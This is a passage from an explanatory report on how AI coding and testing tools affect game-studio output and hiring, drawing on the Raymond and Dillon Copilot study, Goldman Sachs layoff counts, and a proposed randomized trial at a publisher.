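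Autocomplete, which suggests the next lines of code, raised the number of saved code changes by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. This is probably the clearest evidence that results from older tools quickly become outdated. But the full set of tools increased the number of software releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck because they still have to review the code and decide when it is ready.

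Job forecasts depend heavily on how output is measured. AI cuts the labour per code change by 64%, so a studio would need to make 2.8 times as many changes to keep everyone busy. It cuts the labour per release by 23%, so the studio would need only 1.3 times as many releases. Releases are the better measure for game studios because customers don't buy individual code changes.

Demand from players and other customers may be another bottleneck. In four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 but no increase in use of new apps during the apps' first three months. Similarly, AI has helped fill Steam with games that few people play.

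Luke Dicken has asked whether AI improves games' development time, cost or sales enough to justify its price. Gizmodo noted that it may be years before anyone can answer, because games take so long to make. A game started in 2026 might come out in 2031, after the studio had replaced its AI tools several times. If it sold badly, the cause could be the tools, the design or a rival's release that month. A studio would have only one or two games per decade to learn from.

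In 80 Level's *Game AI Expert Explains Where AI Actually Belongs in Game Development*, Dicken gives a different reason for the wait. He argues that AI companies sell below cost, so studios can't calculate their returns until they face the real price, and he thinks this will hurt many of them within about 18 months. He has a point about studios that have never measured what AI is worth to them, but Riot's experiment suggests that testing could remain affordable after a large price rise. Dicken says increases of 10 to 20 times were common when GitHub changed how it charges for its coding assistant. A twentyfold increase would bring Riot's $0.69 run to about $14, still far below the cost of a person's time.

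Dicken's more important argument is that budgets swell largely because leaders restart projects or change direction, so teams build things the studio throws away. "No amount of automated asset generation is going to fix a broken steering wheel," he told 80 Level. If he is right, a trial that times artists and programmers overstates how much sooner a game will come out. Dicken isn't a neutral witness either, since Take-Two laid off his whole team and he prefers older kinds of AI to generative models, but this argument doesn't depend on how good the models are.

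Dicken expects studios to settle on a common set of tools in three to five years, according to Feld. Until then, studies of AI's effect on a whole game will measure a mixture of tools that studios have already abandoned.

### Fewer junior hires and no extra layoffs

Jobs can change much sooner than games, because managers decide whom to hire long before a game is finished. Krafton froze most hiring before it had spent its AI budget.

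*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) provides the best evidence so far of what employers do after adopting AI. It covers 5,414 large companies that already stored their code with GitHub when GitHub launched a business version of Copilot, its AI coding assistant, in January 2023. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

Companies that adopt AI early differ from the rest, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Raymond and Dillon instead compared companies whose GitHub contracts came up for review at different times. GitHub and its customers had set the review dates before Copilot went on sale, and buying it was easier during a review because lawyers and security staff were already involved. A year after their review, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still waiting for theirs. Any difference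 in hiring between these groups was therefore probably due to Copilot.

| Technical staff, a year after the review | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| New hires | −7.6% |
| Open job postings | −14% |
| Departures | No clear change (+2.9%) |
| Total headcount | No clear change (−1.6%) |

Only about a fifth of the companies had adopted Copilot because of the review, so the effect on those companies must be several times larger than 7.6%. Raymond and Dillon estimate it as a 29% fall in quarterly hiring. That estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from a 61% fall to a 9% rise, and even the 7.6% figure is barely statistically significant. Several checks still support the direction of the effect. For instance, hiring of accountants didn't fall after the reviews, which makes a general hiring freeze an unlikely explanation.

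The reduction was mostly in junior hiring, which fell by about 40% for software engineers at companies that adopted Copilot because of the review. Junior hiring held up in technical jobs that involve less coding. There was no clear change in how many experienced engineers companies hired, but those hired had about 1.3 more years of experience on average.

On average, these companies each had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so a 7.6% cut in hiring means 16 fewer hires over a year. An executive who visited them would not notice that change and could truthfully say that he had never seen AI make a team smaller. Looking at team size, as Buser does, would therefore miss the main effect that Raymond and Dillon found.

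Game companies differ from this sample in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. The average company was 47 years old and had more than 8,000 employees, so it resembles Electronic Arts more than a studio of 60 people. The quality assurance engineers in the study do a good deal of coding, unlike testers who play levels by hand, and the study doesn't cover artists or writers. The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions. Agents that do whole tasks could reduce hiring further, though studios might also start more games if programming becomes cheaper.

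### Why other employment studies disagree

In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen drew wide attention with evidence that employment had fallen among young American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Other researchers have found either no effect on employment or faster growth at companies that adopt AI.

Raymond and Dillon offer two explanations for the disagreement. Studies that compare occupations can mistake a slump in one occupation for an effect of AI. Hiring of technical workers began to fall in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, as US interest rates were rising. Studies that compare companies err in the opposite direction, because companies that later adopted AI were already hiring more than others.

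The same data can support both sides. Raymond and Dillon made a simple comparison of companies that adopted Copilot with those that didn't, before and after late 2022. Adopters' hiring fell by 10.1% relative to the others, while their technical headcount rose by 6.7%. A critic of AI could cite the fall in hiring and Buser could cite the rise in headcount, but neither would have shown what effect AI had. Capcom's growing staff doesn't show AI's effect either.

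Still, the better-designed study partly supports Brynjolfsson and his colleagues, since it also finds that beginners lose out, but it attributes less of the overall slump to AI. Technical hiring at the companies in the sample fell 29% between 2022 and 2024, and Copilot accounts for between 10% and 51% of that fall, depending on how many adopters responded like those in the natural experiment.

AI's effect would also be hard to isolate in national counts of game workers before and after 2022, because the slowdown after the pandemic boom would probably have eliminated jobs even without AI. American industry statistics also group game publishers with other software publishers, which makes it hard to track game jobs separately.

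Researchers could learn more by comparing job advertisements for different roles at the same studios. A fall in adverts for junior concept artists might mean that studios now use AI to draw the sketches, or that they have moved the work to a cheaper country. If adverts for junior artists fell much more than adverts for junior producers, and the gap opened after the studios adopted image generators, AI would be a much more likely cause.

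### What Goldman's count of AI layoffs leaves out

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in December 2026. That is about 5,000 a month across all industries, so it is very weak evidence about games.

The count depends on what employers choose to say, as do the reasons in GDC's survey. It leaves out freelancers who lose a client and the fall in hiring that Raymond and Dillon found, and it doesn't subtract jobs that AI created.

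Goldman's economists also estimated that AI caused a net loss of 5,000 to 10,000 jobs a month in the most exposed American industries in 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by Allwork.Space (2026). This is an estimate of how employment differed from what it would have been without AI, whereas the other, similar number adds up companies' announcements. Lichtenberg (2025), in *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs*, reported that Goldman considered AI's role in layoffs modest and unproven across the economy.

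### The studio that didn't adopt AI

Nobody can observe the same studio in the same year both with and without AI. Even Capcom can't know how many developers it would plan to employ without its testing agents. Buser and his critics are therefore both guessing. He assumes that teams would have been no larger without AI, while King's former employees assume that the company would otherwise have kept its level designers.

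Google Cloud may be able to run a study like Raymond and Dillon's, because many game companies rented its servers before it sold them AI. If their contracts come up for review on dates fixed in advance, researchers could compare studios with early and late reviews. But Raymond and Dillon's estimate for adopters was very imprecise even with more than 5,000 companies, and the games industry has far fewer large employers.

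A big publisher could get a clearer answer by introducing a tool to its teams in random order. For example, it could give testing agents to 20 of its 40 teams now and make the other 20 wait. It would then count every paid hour of testing on each game, including hours worked by contractors and outside firms, and record which hours went to beginners. It would also need to track the bugs players report after release, in case the teams with agents save money by testing badly.

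With *n* teams in each group, such a trial can usually detect a difference of about 2.8 × σ × √(2/*n*), where σ is the normal variation between teams. If testing hours typically vary by 30% of the average, 20 teams per group are enough to detect a cut of about 27%, but a cut of 10% could easily go unnoticed. Comparing each team's hours with its own hours on earlier games would help detect smaller cuts.

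The publisher would have to stop the waiting teams from borrowing the agents, and avoid freezing hiring everywhere because it expects the agents to work. It would also have to keep counting jobs after the first year, since Buser's argument depends on whether the studio uses the hours it saves to start another game. By then the waiting teams would have the agents too, so the publisher would need to make them wait for most of a project, and their managers might refuse.

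Even a perfect trial of AI at one publisher would miss jobs lost at rivals whose players switch to that publisher. A researcher who used one of those rivals as the comparison would wrongly conclude that AI protects jobs.
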